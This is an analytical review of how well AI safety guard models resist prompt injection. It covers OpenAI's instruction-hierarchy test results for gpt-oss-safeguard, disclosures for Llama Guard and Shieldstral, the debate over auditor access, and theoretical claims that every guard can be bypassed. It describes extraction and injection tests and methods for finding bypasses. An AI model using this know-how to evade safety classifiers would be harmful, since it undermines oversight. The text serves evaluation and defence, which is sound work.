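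### What developers publish about injection

The Llama Guard paper warns in one sentence that the model "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks" that could alter or bypass its intended use. Inan and colleagues give no test result to support the warning. They hired outside contractors to attack the model, but the aim was to learn what it might write if someone used it as a chatbot. The contractors found no risks beyond those of Llama 2 7B, the model on which Meta built Llama Guard. That finding doesn't show whether injected text changes Llama Guard's safety verdicts.

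OpenAI published test results for gpt-oss-safeguard. It trained the models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages, then tested whether a user's message could override a higher-ranking one. In the prompt-injection test, the user tries to make the model say a phrase that the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. Other tests try to extract the system message, a forbidden phrase or a password. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model resisted. The original gpt-oss models are the ones OpenAI trained the guards from.

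| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Guard, 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Guard, 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system message | 83.2 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Prompt injection | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
| Forbidden phrase, system message | 91.2 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| Forbidden phrase, developer message | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |
| Password, system message | 96.5 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Password, developer message | 100.0 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

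(For the phrase and password tests, OpenAI labels the last column as the 120-billion-parameter guard a second time, evidently by mistake.)

The guards did worse than the original models in 10 of the 12 comparisons. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why. Training a model to classify content may weaken some of its earlier training to follow the ranking, but these results cannot confirm this.

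OpenAI tested the guards as chatbots, a use it does not recommend, and measured whether they said or revealed something forbidden, so none of these figures is a bypass rate. A model that fails this test might still classify the same text correctly when it has a policy to apply. OpenAI does not give the number of cases, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals.

OpenAI argues that following the ranking is less important for these models because users should not interact with them directly. That is reasonable for the password test. But in the recommended setup, the policy goes in the system message and the untrusted content goes in the user message, so a guard still has to keep the content from overriding the policy. The prompt-injection and forbidden-phrase results therefore give a reason to test the guards' verdicts in the same way.

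Mistral warns in Shieldstral's model card that very long documents and adversarial or obfuscated inputs, such as encoded text or text in another alphabet, can make the guard less reliable. Those two examples disguise the content without imitating the prompt. The card's benchmark tables cover several kinds of safety classification, but none measures injection. A developer choosing between these three guards therefore cannot use these documents to compare how often injection would change their verdicts.

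### Whether auditors need to see inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying, and searches that use the weights can find failures that people would be unlikely to discover, such as those triggered by text that looks meaningless. A black-box test can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. They also worry that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public or regulators unjustified confidence in the system.

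The main objection is that the model could leak, which could expose its developer's trade secrets and help people misuse it. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without taking the weights away. A developer could run the auditors' analyses on its own servers or let them work at its offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws could require auditors to keep information confidential and remain independent, as they do for financial auditors.

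On-site audits require people to travel to the developer's premises and work there. Remote access is hard to design because some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues admit that balancing flexibility and security is an open research problem, and that even full access does not guarantee a good audit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access in AI auditing, argues that auditors need at least black-box access. With it, they can easily query a system many times, use the same methods whatever the model's design, and see how the system would behave in practice. It also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that higher stakes call for deeper access.

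For open-weight guards such as Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, the security objection to access largely disappears because anyone, including an attacker, can already download the weights. A tester who uses only the verdicts may therefore have less information than a real attacker. Outsiders usually lack the full training data, so they can't check whether it included the attacks used in the test. The dispute over access still applies in full to private guards such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner.

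However, access to a model's weights may help less with text than with images. Casper and colleagues explain that methods that adjust an input step by step work less easily on words, because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. They also note that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with attacks that use the weights. They still recommend using both kinds of attack, because the two tend to find different failures.

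### Whether every guard has a prompt that defeats it

Even with unlimited access, no one could test every possible text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different sequences of 100 tokens. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that there is also a mathematical limit. NIST, where he works, announced the journal version in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

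The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. Vassilev imagines a checker that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. He then takes a prompt x that the policy forbids and considers this statement:

every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one makes another. The statement must therefore be true for some forbidden prompts.

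Suppose the checker could accept a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof and output the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts. The program's length would be a fixed number of bits plus about log₂(n) bits to store n. Storing n = 1,000,000 takes only about 20 bits. Once n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits yet outputs that prompt, which contradicts the statement, so the checker can never accept such a proof.

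This argument shows that some true statements about forbidden prompts are unprovable, but those statements are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as ones that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A guard could flag every one of them without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs each one, so it does not follow that some prompt must get past the guard.

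A guard that flags everything is a simple counterexample, since no harmful prompt gets past it, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless prompt. A claim about the limits of guards therefore has to consider both missed harmful prompts and flagged harmless ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, considers both kinds of error for guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run. It shows that, for certain kinds of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one. An algorithm can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones.

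Vassilev's practical conclusion may well be right even though his proof does not establish it, because guards make mistakes on ordinary text and attackers have an enormous number of texts to choose from. But a successful prompt can exist and still be hard to find. Vassilev emphasises that the proof does not include a method for finding one, and that updating the guardrails can stop prompts that used to work. The aim, in the words NIST quotes, is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

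*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper on filtering prompts, constructs a language model that harmful prompts can exploit. The construction assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many computers work on them. Producing the harmful prompts takes about as long as producing innocent ones, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the two apart. This matters for guards because developers usually want them to run faster than the main model. However, the result shows only that such a model can exist, so it does not establish how hard it is to get past any guard now in use.

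To measure how hard a guard is to bypass, testers need to record how many attempts each bypass took, what access the attacker had and how much computing time the search used. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, compared with a million if the chance is one in a million. A test of 100 attempts could easily find no bypasses in either case.
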